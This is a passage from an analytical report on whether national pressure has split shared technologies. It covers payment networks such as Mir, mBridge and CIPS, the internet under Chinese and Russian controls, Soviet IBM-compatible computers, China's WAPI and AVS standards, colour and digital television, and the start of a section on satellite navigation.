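Phone payments have divided further. National instant-payment systems use different codes, apps and ways of identifying accounts, so an Indian customer cannot pay a German shop by UPI unless someone has built a link between the two countries' systems. Such links are adapters and are fairly cheap to build, but most pairs of countries do not have one.

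Russia and China copied SWIFT's formats in the networks they built to gain independence from it, and they had good reason to. A bank that already uses SWIFT can join a second network with the same formats at little extra cost. A national format would have discouraged the foreign banks that the two countries most needed.

### Mir abroad, before and after secondary sanctions

Mir succeeded in Russia. It had 25.7 percent of the market at the end of 2021. By 2024 it accounted for two thirds of card transactions, and there were 400.6 million Mir cards by the start of 2025, according to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System Oversight Results 2024* (2025). The share of Visa and Mastercard cards had fallen below 17 percent by May 2026, according to Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026).

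Abroad, Mir depended on banks that had other business to protect. In March 2022 it was accepted in eight countries, which the trade publication The Paypers lists as Turkey, Vietnam and six former Soviet republics, though many shops there could not take the cards. It was also accepted in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two territories under Russian control. On 15 September 2022, the US Treasury warned foreign banks about Mir. According to a summary of the guidance by the law firm Willkie, Mir's operator was not itself under full sanctions, but a foreign bank that signed a new or expanded agreement with it risked being accused of helping Russia evade sanctions. Penalties on outsiders for dealing with a sanctions target are called *secondary sanctions*.

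All five Turkish banks that processed Mir cards withdrew within the month, as did Uzbekistan's national processing centre and Kazakhstan's largest bank. American Banker's *U.S. sanctions threat zaps Russia's homegrown Mir cards in setback* reports that banks in six of the nine countries that had signed up to Mir dropped it within two months. Turkey had not joined the sanctions on Russia, and neither had most of the others. "The concern on secondary sanctions outweighs the interest in commission incomes," the president of a Russian payments association told the publication. In 2024 the United States placed Mir's operator under full sanctions.

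In November 2026 Alla Bakina, a Bank of Russia official, said that Mir worked in 13 countries but refused to name them, to protect its partners from sanctions (Balakirev, 2026, *В Центробанке сообщили о работе карты "Мир" в 13 странах*). By this count Mir reaches more countries than it did before the warning. But a country may count because of one small bank, and travellers cannot rely on a card if its operator will not say where it works. Before September 2022 the list was public and included Turkey, one of the most popular destinations for Russian tourists.

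The United States controlled neither Mir nor the Turkish banks, but it could still influence the banks' use of Mir because they needed access to dollars. Russia has tried to work around this influence with account-to-account transfers. By the end of 2024, its instant-payment system could send money to 50 foreign banks, though they also risk losing access to dollars.

### mBridge and the withdrawal of the BIS

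A project called mBridge tries to do without correspondent banks, which message networks and cards leave in place. Participating central banks issue digital versions of their currencies on a shared ledger, and commercial banks use these to pay each other directly. The project began in 2021 with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Switzerland that serves central banks.

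The BIS left in October 2024, saying that it had "graduated out" and denying any political reason, although the United States had reportedly lobbied it to leave (Ma 2026, *China suffers another setback in effort to de-dollarize global finance*). Saudi Arabia's central bank, which had joined as an observer in 2023, left in May 2025, saying that its trial was complete. Its departure became public only in September 2026. Either institution's explanation could be true, but both had reasons to avoid a public dispute with Washington.

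The project has kept growing without them. Macau has joined, and by early 2026 the platform had processed more than $55 billion, about 2,500 times the 2022 figure. In July the Bank of China used it for two transfers of over $1.7 billion each (Wu, 2026, *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform's largest transfers yet*). PYMNTS's *China Takes On Swift With New Cross-Border Payment System* (2026) says China is preparing a commercial launch. China has also started a separate platform for cross-border payments in its digital currency, and 26 banks had joined it by June (Li, 2026, *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform*).

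mBridge's 2,500-fold growth to $55 billion implies a starting figure of about $22 million, and the new total is still less than 3 percent of what CHIPS handles on an average day. But of all these systems, mBridge is the most likely to lead to a technical split between banks, because a bank cannot join it simply by sending familiar messages over another network.

### Fragmentation or marginal backups

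Cipriani and colleagues judged in January 2023 that none of the alternatives to SWIFT had been especially successful. They put the payment volume of CIPS at about 0.3 percent of SWIFT's, and noted that most CIPS transactions still used SWIFT for messaging. They thought the short-term goal might be only to have a backup and gain experience.

CIPS started with 195 direct and indirect participants. By June 2026 it had 1,829 and reached more than 5,200 banks in 192 countries and regions, according to Liang (2026), in *Le système de paiement interbancaire transfrontalier en yuans couvre désormais 192 pays*. The value of its payments rose from about 80 trillion yuan in 2021 to 175 trillion in 2024. *Turning Chinese* (Light, 2025) reports that the 2024 total came from only 8.2 million transactions. Daily payments averaged a record 920.5 billion yuan in March 2026 and later fell to 674 billion, according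 to FXC Intelligence (2026). The number of SPFS participants fell from 584 in 2024 to 573 in mid-2026, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). TASS, the Russian state news agency, counts 177 foreign participants from 24 countries at the end of 2024.

The established systems remain much larger. The CHIPS figure comes from Payments Dive, and the Visa, Mastercard and UPI figures come from their operators. SWIFT's messages include securities trades, so they are not directly comparable with CIPS payments.

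| Type of system | Newer system | Established system |
|---|---|---|
| Bank messaging | SPFS: 573 participants (mid-2026) | SWIFT: over 11,000 institutions (2020) |
| Daily number | CIPS: about 36,000 payments (March 2026) | SWIFT: 37.7 million messages (2020) |
| Large payments, daily value | CIPS: $99–134 billion (spring 2026) | CHIPS: $2,014 billion (2025) |
| Retail payments, yearly number | UPI: about 172 billion (2024) | Visa: about 234 billion; Mastercard: about 159 billion (2024) |

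UPI is the exception, because it already handles more payments than Mastercard. Nearly all UPI payments are domestic, so their number is weak evidence of whether a national system can replace an international one.

The yuan's share of global payments is 3 to 4 percent in SWIFT's statistics. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, puts the share at 6 to 7 percent after adding CIPS and transfers within banks. Pan has an interest in the higher figure, but SWIFT's statistics do increasingly miss payments as traffic moves to other systems.

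Fragmentation has already happened for Russia, which in February 2026 settled 60 percent of its foreign trade in roubles and only 13.1 percent in the currencies of countries it calls unfriendly, according to TASS's *Share of ruble payments in foreign trade reaches record 60% in February* (2026). Most other countries show little sign of it, and the value of payments through CHIPS rose by 9 percent in 2025. The parallel systems are small globally, but they have kept a sanctioned economy's domestic payments running. That may satisfy a government that mainly wants insurance, even if its system never attracts many foreign users.

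### Episode records

The records group the systems by technology, so SPFS and CIPS share one row. This report does not count the exclusion of a bank or cardholder as a split if sanctions are the only cause, although the practical effect on a Russian traveller is much the same. A broader definition would count the first two rows as splits.

| Technology | Year and cause of pressure | Split? | First practical adapter | Outcome |
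|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messaging | 2012; Iran's exclusion, then the threat to Russia | No | Not needed | Common formats; sanctions still exclude Iranian and many Russian banks in December 2026 |
| Card networks | 2002, China's protection of UnionPay; 2014, sanctions on Russian banks | No | Not needed; cards can carry two networks | Similar technology; contracts and sanctions limit acceptance |
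| Instant phone payments | 2016 in India, mainly domestic aims; 2020 in Europe, reliance on foreign networks | Yes, though no common system existed before | Link between India and Singapore, 2023 | Still divided in December 2026, with links between some countries |
| Central bank digital currencies | 2021; mBridge and the digital euro | Too early to classify | Not applicable | mBridge in limited use; digital euro in preparation |

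## A shared core with national controls on top: the internet

Mobile users in parts of Russia can often load only government-approved websites. Their phones still send data in the same format as phones in Canada, and foreign sites would open if the filters were off. As with bank messaging, control of the internet has divided much further than the technology. Countries have shared the same technical core since the 1990s, although several governments have tried to replace parts of it or prepared to run their own versions.

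### What happens when someone opens a web page

When someone in Lisbon opens a Wikipedia article, the browser first looks up the site's name in the *domain name system* (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. The search starts at the *root*, a master list of the servers that handle each ending, such as .org or .ru. The computer then sends its request in *packets*, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address in the format set by the Internet Protocol (IP). The packets cross several separately run networks, called *autonomous systems*, which exchange lists of the addresses each can reach. The browser also checks a certificate showing that the site is genuine, and encrypts the connection.

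A government can interfere at any of these steps, but only some kinds of interference make the technology incompatible.

| Layer | What it does | Sign of a technical split | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical links | Carry signals by cable, radio or satellite | Networks need converters to connect | Common |
| Addressing and routing | Deliver packets | One network cannot read another's packets | Common, with two versions of IP |
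| Names | Turn names into addresses | Rival roots give different answers | One root, with national filtering |
| Applications | Run the web, email and messaging | Software rejects the other side's data | Mostly common; Russian certificates are an exception |
| Content | Consists of what people read, send and buy | None, because divisions here are legal or commercial | Heavily restricted in several countries |

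Drake and colleagues similarly separate fragmentation "of" the internet, which affects its infrastructure, from fragmentation "on" the internet, which affects what people can do there.

The largest technical division in the core is between the IPv4 and IPv6 versions of IP, but no government caused it, so it is not an episode. IPv4 has too few addresses, so in 1996 engineers defined IPv6 as a replacement with more. Most networks run both or translate between them. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) puts IPv6 at about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013. By the end of 2025, nearly half of Google's users had it. *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation* (Hill) attributes the slow change to network effects.

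### TCP/IP against OSI and Minitel

In the 1970s engineers disagreed about how distant computers should exchange data. IBM and Europe's state telephone monopolies favoured *virtual circuits*, which set up a connection before any data moves, like a phone call. Researchers including Louis Pouzin in France and Vint Cerf in the United States preferred *datagrams*, packets that travel independently. In 1975 the international standards committee for telephone authorities rejected a datagram proposal. Cerf then joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, to develop the protocols now known as TCP/IP.

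Other researchers turned to the International Organization for Standardization. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed that it write a full set of network standards, which became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). According to Russell, they wanted to open the market to competition with IBM and the telephone monopolies. The committee published its basic model in 1984, and governments in Europe, North America and Asia supported it. Even the United States government, which had paid for TCP/IP, decided to adopt OSI. The Defense Department accepted a 1985 recommendation to move to OSI, and the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990.

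But TCP/IP was already working. ARPA had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, and it required everyone on its own network, the ARPANET, to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. OSI's committees were open to any interested party and moved slowly. Their computer and telephone engineers never settled the argument over datagrams, so they put both designs into the standard, which made it larger and more complicated. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?", and by the mid-1990s the project was over.

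Russell mainly blames the committee process. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, agrees with most of this history but gives more weight to TCP/IP's head start in users. The dates support Chiappa, because the American purchasing rule took effect more than seven years after the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP. Government support for OSI never produced rival national networks, because governments on both sides of the Atlantic backed the same standard.

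France did build a national system. In a 1978 report, Simon Nora and Alain Minc warned the French president that IBM could dominate the country's information networks. The state telephone authority launched Minitel nationwide in 1982 and gave households free terminals, which they used to look up phone numbers, book trains and chat. About 25 million people used it in the late 1990s. Minitel terminals could not open web pages, and their display format differed from those of similar British and German services.

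Software for personal computers let people reach Minitel services without a Minitel terminal, so they could move to the web gradually. France Télécom closed Minitel in June 2012, long after the web had replaced it for most purposes. Ending this split cost little because the phone lines stayed in place and people were buying computers anyway.

### China's filters

China connected to the global internet in 1994 and began filtering it within a few years. International traffic passes through a small number of gateways belonging to state-controlled operators, where equipment known as the Great Firewall inspects it. When someone looks up a banned site, the firewall can send a false address before the real answer arrives. It can also drop packets or forge a message that ends the connection. These methods depend on China using the same protocols as the rest of the internet, because a browser would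 ignore a forged reply in a format it did not recognise.

Packets still cross China's border unless a filter stops them, but the state can stop far more of them than it usually does. For 74 minutes on 20 August 2025, its firewall broke ordinary encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world.

Foreign researchers can also place equipment on Chinese networks, with some effort. *Split Skies* (2026) describes extending a *network telescope*, a set of computers that record unsolicited traffic, into the Asia-Pacific region and mainland China. Local business practices and strict sign-up requirements caused more trouble than technical design, and the researchers eventually used the Chinese cloud company Tencent. The new machines recorded heavy regional scanning (automated probing for reachable computers) that comparison machines in the West missed. The traffic observed inside the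 region can therefore differ from that observed elsewhere, even where the packets have the same format.

### Russia's preparations to run alone

Russia's internet developed with thousands of providers and few built-in controls, and most of the population was using foreign platforms before serious censorship began. The official purpose of its "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, is to keep the Russian part of the internet working if other countries cut it off. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) describes what the government has built or planned since then:

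- Nearly all internet providers have installed state filtering equipment, with which the regulator, Roskomnadzor, can block, slow or reroute traffic.
- Providers have had to use a national version of DNS since January 2021. It could keep Russian names working if the root servers abroad stopped answering.
- The government began issuing its own website certificates in 2022, after sanctions led some foreign companies to stop supplying Russian sites.
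- In November 2024 officials announced a national system for checking routes, which could help keep domestic traffic inside the country.

The national DNS lets the state change or remove individual answers without setting up a rival root. In February 2026 Roskomnadzor tested restricting YouTube by deleting it from the system, according to Jamestown's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control*. Earlier blocking through DNS was patchy. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) queried more than 59,000 Russian DNS servers over two weeks in April 2024 and found no nationwide block on any name it tested. TransTeleCom, one of the largest providers, blocked the study-help website Course Hero on only 19 percent of its servers.

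The certificates come closest to a technical split. Among commonly used browsers, only Russia's Yandex and Atom trust them automatically. Users of other browsers who visit a site that relies on one have to install the state's certificate by hand or accept it despite a warning. Installing it could allow the state to intercept their encrypted traffic. If this arrangement continues, it will pass the five-year threshold in 2027. But only some Russian sites depend on these certificates, and those sites could quickly return to foreign certificates if the issuers would serve them.

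Russia has carried out at least seven drills since December 2019 to isolate its internet from the rest of the world. The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test 'sovereign internet'* (2024) reports that users in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to foreign sites in December 2024, and that the outage in Dagestan lasted about 24 hours. Some services of the Russian company Yandex also failed, which suggests that they still depended on connections abroad. A month later, Global Voices' *Shutting down the net* (2025) concluded that Russia did not yet have a separate internet. A decree in force since March 2026 provides for central management of the network in an emergency, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in Odessa Journal's *Foreign Intelligence Service*. Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet* reports that Russian lawmakers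 deny any plan to disconnect from the global internet.

Mobile restrictions have affected far more people than the drills. Re: Russia's *Whitelists For Dark Times* (2025) cites monitors who counted 69 mobile shutdowns in the month after they began in May 2025, 622 in June and about 60 a day in July. Officials said the shutdowns defended against Ukrainian drones, but only 78 of 230 regional shutdowns in May and June coincided with drone strikes. The government also introduced *whitelists*, which allow access only to approved sites, and 57 regions had used them by the end of November 2025.

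In March 2026 the authorities partially shut down mobile internet in Moscow and St Petersburg. *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, cites preliminary estimates that Moscow businesses lost about 1 billion roubles ($12.5 million) a day. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports that Amnezia, which provides tools for evading the blocks, counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. Amnezia's methods differ from those of the monitor that counted shutdowns in 2025, so its figure does not show that they have become rarer. Wired connections often keep working. Antoniuk (2026), in *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits*, reports that the government left Wi-Fi and approved sites available when it restricted mobile access in central Moscow from 27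 to 29 October.

Russia is also extending its controls to lower layers of the network. In August 2026 its digital ministry told hosting companies to move whitelisted sites to separate blocks of IP addresses, according to The Moscow Times. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) describes the measure as part of a campaign against banned content on approved sites. The new blocks would still contain ordinary IP addresses, so any foreign network could reach them if the filters allowed it.

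Many Russians get around the filters with a *virtual private network* (VPN), which sends packets through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, usually abroad. A VPN works like an adapter, except that it overcomes a deliberate block instead of a difference in technology. Re: Russia estimates from download figures that VPN use rose from 4 percent in 2021 to 42 percent in 2022. After Roskomnadzor began slowing YouTube in 2024, traffic to the site fell by about three quarters, but its monthly audience fell by only 26 percent. Roskomnadzor blocked 258 VPN services in the first ten months of 2025, and providers keep changing their methods to restore access, much as AOL's competitors did.

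### Disputes over the core

Some governments have tried to give states more authority over the internet through the ITU, the UN agency that had failed to unify 3G. At a treaty conference in Dubai in December 2012, Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage internet names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal, but the final treaty still mentioned network security and spam, and an attached resolution encouraged the ITU to take part in internet governance. Eighty-nine countries signed, but 55, including the United States and most EU members, did not. The treaty created no rival protocol, and traffic between signatories and non-signatories continued as before.

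In September 2019, Huawei and several Chinese partners proposed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) a replacement for the Internet Protocol (IP), called New IP. They argued that IP could not guarantee delivery times for uses such as remote surgery, and they wanted addresses of varying length. Critics answered that other bodies were already working on these problems, and that the design might make it easier to track users or cut them off. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains IP, saw no need for a replacement, and the ITU's study groups dropped the proposal by the end of 2020. Huawei said it had started building parts of the technology, but no public network runs on it.

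A rival DNS root would cause a clearer split, because the same name could lead to different sites in different countries. In 2006 press reports predicted that China would leave the common root. Chinese providers were already offering domain names ending in Chinese characters, which the global system did not recognise. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the root, added endings in Chinese, Cyrillic and Arabic script in 2010, which removed much of the reason for a separate root. In 2017 Russia's Security Council called for an independent DNS for the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) by August 2018, but none has appeared.

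ICANN has also faced pressure to exclude a country. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government asked it to revoke .ru and two other Russian domain endings and to shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN refused within days, saying that it could not take such a step alone and that its job was to keep the internet working. Russian domain names still work worldwide. SWIFT disconnected Russian banks in March 2022 because EU regulations required it to, but no government gave ICANN a comparable order. ICANN's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it would do under a legal order, and Russia can still regard its national DNS as a useful safeguard.

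In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed WSIS+20, its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, after earlier mandates of five and ten years. The forum is for discussion and cannot set standards, so ICANN, the regional address registries and the IETF keep their technical roles.

### Fragmentation or alignment

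Mueller, in *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, argues that most of what people call fragmentation is really "alignment", an attempt to fit a global network to national borders. Governments do this when they filter content or require companies to store data within the country. Mueller says both democracies and authoritarian states do this. Every autonomous system has always chosen which packets to accept, so the internet was never uniform in that sense. But they all use the same protocols, and every attempt to break that compatibility has failed because of network effects.

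In Drake and colleagues' terms, Russia's whitelists are governmental fragmentation, foreign companies' withdrawal from Russia is commercial, and the untrusted certificates are technical. They warn that a purely technical definition misses how people use the internet. The Internet Society's *About the Internet Fragmentation Explainer* defines fragmentation more broadly, including any policy that undermines an open, global network. EU Cyber Direct's *Internet fragmentation why it matters for Europe* calls fragmentation "now a reality" and says Europe's own rules contribute to it.

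People gain little from shared protocols if they cannot reach each other, so Mueller's distinction does not help them much. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who turns on a VPN to message friends abroad on WhatsApp, then turns it off to buy a train ticket because the Russian Railways site rejects VPN users. The designer then checks a second phone for messages from clients.

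The distinction between shared protocols and national controls helps in estimating how long a division will last. Common protocols make it easy to reconnect, but they do not give a government any reason to do so. If Russia removed its filters, most foreign sites would load the same day on the phones people already own. Habits and companies that grew up behind the filters would change more slowly. The same would be true in China, where people would still have their contacts and payment accounts on WeChat.

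Isolating a national network is costly. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) cites an estimate that government internet shutdowns cost the world economy $19.7 billion in 2025. It also uses three sets of monitoring data to document a sharp rise in Russian blocking and disruption since 2022. These data mostly measure whether people can reach sites and services. There is much less evidence on whether the routing and name systems are diverging, so a slow technical separation could go unnoticed for some time.

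### Episode records

Several attempts to change the same technology share a row, because counting each failure separately would make splits look rarer than they are. The 2012 treaty dispute has no row because it didn't involve a rival standard. Four splits that people predicted or planned had not happened by December 2026: a separate Chinese root, a BRICS name system, a public network using New IP, and Russia's lasting disconnection from the global internet.

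| Technology | Year and cause of pressure | Split? | First practical adapter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National online services | 1978; French fear of IBM's dominance, which led to Minitel | Yes | Minitel software for personal computers, 1980s | Reconverged on the web by the early 2000s; Minitel closed in 2012 |
| Early network protocols | By 1985; government support for OSI | No; OSI had few users | Email gateways, late 1980s | TCP/IP became the common standard by the mid-1990s |
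| Internet Protocol and routing | Late 1990s, China's filtering; 2019, New IP and Russia's law | No | Not needed; VPNs evade filters | Common protocols, with legal restrictions in December 2026 |
| Domain name system | 2006, China's own endings; 2017, Russia's BRICS plan; 2022, Ukraine's request | No | Not needed | One root in December 2026, with national filtering |
| Website certificates | 2022; sanctions on Russia | Too early to classify | Manual installation, by 2023 | Still divided in December 2026 for some Russian sites |

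## Other national standards: computers, Wi-Fi, television, satellite navigation, car charging

Railways, phones, payments and the internet are well documented, partly because their divisions affected so many people. A base rate should also include cases that attracted less attention. This section's cases include the Soviet Union, which had limited access to foreign computers, and a group of Chinese standards that researchers had listed before anyone knew how they would turn out.

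### Soviet computers under export controls

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. CoCom's restrictions on computers are the closest precedent for the current American controls on AI chips, although the Soviet Union had also isolated itself. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, writes that Soviet leaders wanted an independent capability in a strategic technology and did not at first see how useful computers would be. They also restricted their specialists' travel abroad.

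In 1951 Soviet engineers completed the MESM, the first electronic computer in continental Europe that stored its own program. By 1961 they had developed almost two dozen digital models, but factories had built only a few hundred machines across all the mass-produced models. Users had to do their own maintenance, and some altered their machines so much that they could no longer share software with other users of the same model. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* reports that many of the machines' technical solutions differed greatly from Western practice and international standards.

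By the early 1960s Soviet planners wanted a compatible family of small and large computers that could run the same programs. Their first attempt, the Ural-10 series, went into production in 1965. It was hard to program and poorly suited to data processing, and Goodman doubts that factories made more than 1,000 over at least seven years of production. IBM launched its own compatible family, System/360, at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 machines by 1970.

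Work on a replacement, the Unified System (known as ES or Ryad), began in 1966. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, describes the options in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. Talks with French companies produced no usable proposal. Britain's ICL and Germany's Siemens offered licences for less than IBM's prices, but the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency in time. At the end of 1969 it decided to copy System/360. Levin had leaned towards that choice since 1966, so he has some reason to present it as sensible. The idea may be older still, since Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences leaked a decision to imitate System/360 at least five years before the official date.

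The main attraction of IBM's System/360 for Soviet planners was its software. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of working years on programs that a Soviet machine could run if it accepted the same instructions. Soviet users had little software of their own to lose, so the domestic designs were easy to abandon. IBM's manuals and programs were also easy to get, because the company had to supply them to thousands of customers, and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of its documents. Goodman saw no effective way for the United States to withhold this material and thought that a serious attempt would have hurt Americans more than the Soviets. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) emphasizes caution even more than software, since IBM's design had already succeeded in mass production.

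Out of national pride, some officials in the Soviet bloc objected to copying IBM. But East Germany had already started doing so and argued that the joint project should too. The governments wanted to control the production of their computers, and they could do that without controlling the standard.

The engineers copied IBM's instructions and interfaces but had to design most of the hardware themselves. IBM's *microcode*, the lowest level of control software, was practically useless because their circuits ran at different speeds. Compatibility varied as a result. An East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet-designed ES-1020. The operating systems kept IBM's commands and messages in English, so some operators worked with dictionaries.

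IBM first produced System/360 machines in 1964–65, and the Soviet bloc began producing its equivalents, the first ES models, in 1972. IBM's next family, System/370, appeared in 1970–71, and Goodman expected production of the Soviet-bloc equivalents to start between 1979 and 1982. The CIA estimated that Soviet-bloc products were about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of around fifteen years. The fifteen-year figure is based on a forecast and describes computers in use, which are usually older than those on sale.

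Export controls explain only part of this lag. Goodman puts much of the blame on the planned economy, in which a factory's most important target might be the number of processors it made, whether or not customers could use them. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. Copying also caused delay, because Soviet engineers waited to see which Western designs succeeded. And once users depended on IBM's software, later Soviet models had to stay compatible with it. Soviet-bloc minicomputers also followed American designs, from Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation.

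### Five Chinese standards of the early 2000s

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, which limited its use of tariffs and quotas to protect its industries. Its ministries backed domestic technical standards instead. By 2005 researchers were discussing five of them as a group: WAPI for Wi-Fi security, AVS for video compression, IGRS for connecting home devices, EVD for video discs, and TD-SCDMA for 3G phones. These five are unusually good evidence for a base rate because they were grouped before anyone knew their outcomes.

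WAPI, China's own security standard for Wi-Fi, came closest to causing an abrupt split. China had a genuine complaint, because Wi-Fi's original encryption was easy to break and a full replacement was late. In *WAPI*, Gao (2008) recounts how the government announced in November 2003 that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless networking equipment without the standard. The government treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and gave it to only eleven Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of these companies, many of them competitors. The government then gave manufacturers until 1 June 2004 to comply.

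Intel announced in April 2004 that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips, and Broadcom, the largest maker of wireless chips, also objected. Only one Chinese company, Founder, had obtained certification for WAPI products, but they were too expensive to produce, and its access points did not work with ordinary Wi-Fi. Enforcing the WAPI rule would therefore have left China with almost no usable equipment. On 21 April, China agreed to suspend the rule indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status" in the WTO.

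China kept promoting WAPI by other means. In December 2005 it told government offices to give priority to domestic wireless technology. It also submitted WAPI to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members voted in a five-month ballot that ended in March 2006. WAPI received 8 of 30 votes, while 802.11i, the improved security standard for Wi-Fi, received 24 of 31. Some members objected that China had not disclosed the algorithm. According to the Linux kernel documentation, China had declassified it in January 2006, during the ballot.

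A second mandate had a milder effect. CIO's *Apple tweaks Wi-Fi iPhone use China protocol* reports that Chinese regulators began approving phones with wireless networking in 2009, but only if they supported WAPI. Apple removed Wi-Fi from its first iPhone for the Chinese market. It had also submitted a model with both Wi-Fi and WAPI for testing, according to press reports cited in Fortune's *China Unicom signs iPhone deal* (2009). A phone can support both because WAPI replaces only the security part of Wi-Fi. China's mobile operators also backed WAPI, though a Beijing consultant quoted in IT World Canada's *China pushes WAPI in mobile phones* thought they would not have chosen it without government pressure.

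AVS, a Chinese standard for compressing sound and video, has done better. The workgroup behind it dates from June 2002 and aimed, according to AVS, to develop efficient and economical technology. Chips that decode video usually handle several formats, so supporting another adds little to their cost. Chinese broadcasters adopted AVS, and in July 2022 DVB, an industry body whose television standards are common in Europe and elsewhere, approved the third version, AVS3. It was the first format DVB had accepted from the Chinese workgroup, and DVB offers it as one option among several. A presentation from DVB (2025) lists trials that combine AVS3 with DVB's system for internet television, with 15 channels and ten types of receiver by September 2025. Much like China's version of 4G, AVS became part of a wider standard, though this took twenty years.

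Lenovo and other Chinese companies started IGRS in 2003 so that televisions, computers and phones in a home could find each other and share files. *The Political Economy of Standards Coalitions* (Kennedy, 2006) used home and wireless networking as examples to explain why China had failed to commercialise new standards. IGRS became an international standard in 2010, but few manufacturers outside China used it.

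EVD, also launched in 2003, was a response to the cost of DVD patents. It stored high-definition video on ordinary DVD discs using a compression format from the American company On2. Few films came out on EVD, and it had disappeared from the market by about 2010. Its players could also play DVDs, so buyers lost little.

Of the five, only TD-SCDMA led to a split, because the Chinese government controlled both the mobile licences and the largest operator. It had no comparable control over which disc players people bought. It had considerable power over imports, but using it to enforce WAPI would have deprived Chinese businesses of equipment.

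The brief *Technology Standards in China* (Breznitz and Murphree, 2013) finds that none of China's own standards had won significant support abroad and most had limited success at home. But they were useful in negotiations, because foreign patent holders lowered their licence fees to discourage Chinese rivals. Those fees had made up more than half of the wholesale price of a DVD player. A government can therefore gain from a national standard even if hardly anyone adopts it.

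One split in five cases is a fair summary of this group, but these cases are less informative than five unrelated ones would be, because the same government promoted all five standards within a few years and its experience with one affected how it handled the others. The group also omits any proposals that officials dropped before researchers noticed them.

### Colour and digital television

Countries already used different numbers of lines and pictures per second for black-and-white television. The United States approved its colour system, NTSC, in 1953. It added a colour signal that older sets ignored, but small timing errors during transmission could change the colours on the screen. European engineers developed two systems that addressed this problem. The French system, SECAM, sends two colour components on alternate lines, and the set stores each one until the other arrives. PAL, from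 the West German company Telefunken, reverses one component on every second line so that the errors largely cancel out.

European countries tried to agree on one color television system at international meetings in 1965 and 1966. Just before the first meeting, France and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to cooperate on SECAM. President de Gaulle's government wanted to support French industry and reduce American influence. Most of Western Europe chose PAL, while the Soviet Union and most of its allies chose SECAM. French and Soviet backing for SECAM was a case of sovereignty pressure, while Telefunken's PAL competed with NTSC as an ordinary industrial rival.

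Many East Germans had their sets modified to watch West German programmes in colour. After reunification in 1990, Germany moved the east from SECAM to PAL, and several other countries in Eastern Europe did the same during the 1990s. The switch was fairly easy by then because many sets could already receive both systems. France and Russia kept SECAM until they closed their analogue services.

The move to digital television required new transmitters and receivers, so in principle it was as good an opportunity to unify standards as a new generation of mobile phones. Governments had already missed one opportunity in 1986, when Japan proposed its high-definition system as a world standard, with American support. European governments blocked it and funded a rival, HD-MAC, which they abandoned in 1993 as digital technology overtook both systems. The United States then adopted ATSC, Europe DVB, Japan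 ISDB and China its own standard, DTMB. Marukawa counts five digital broadcast standards and notes that national governments usually support only one. A new division therefore replaced the old one, with somewhat different boundaries. Brazil, for instance, had used a version of PAL but chose a modified form of Japan's digital standard in 2006, and most of South America followed.

Television stayed divided when mobile phones converged because viewers gain very little from a common broadcast standard. People rarely take a television abroad, and broadcasters can convert a foreign programme before they transmit it. In Puffert's simulations, railways hardly ever unified under similar conditions. Manufacturers save money by making one product for every market, but they can fit different tuners into otherwise similar sets. Cheap replacement makes reconvergence possible, but it doesn't give anyone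 much reason to pursue it.

### Satellite navigation

A navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. It normally needs four satellites, because it has to find three coordinates and the error in its own clock. The United States built GPS for its armed forces and declared it fully operational in 1995. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it could also deny the signal to an enemy in a war zone.

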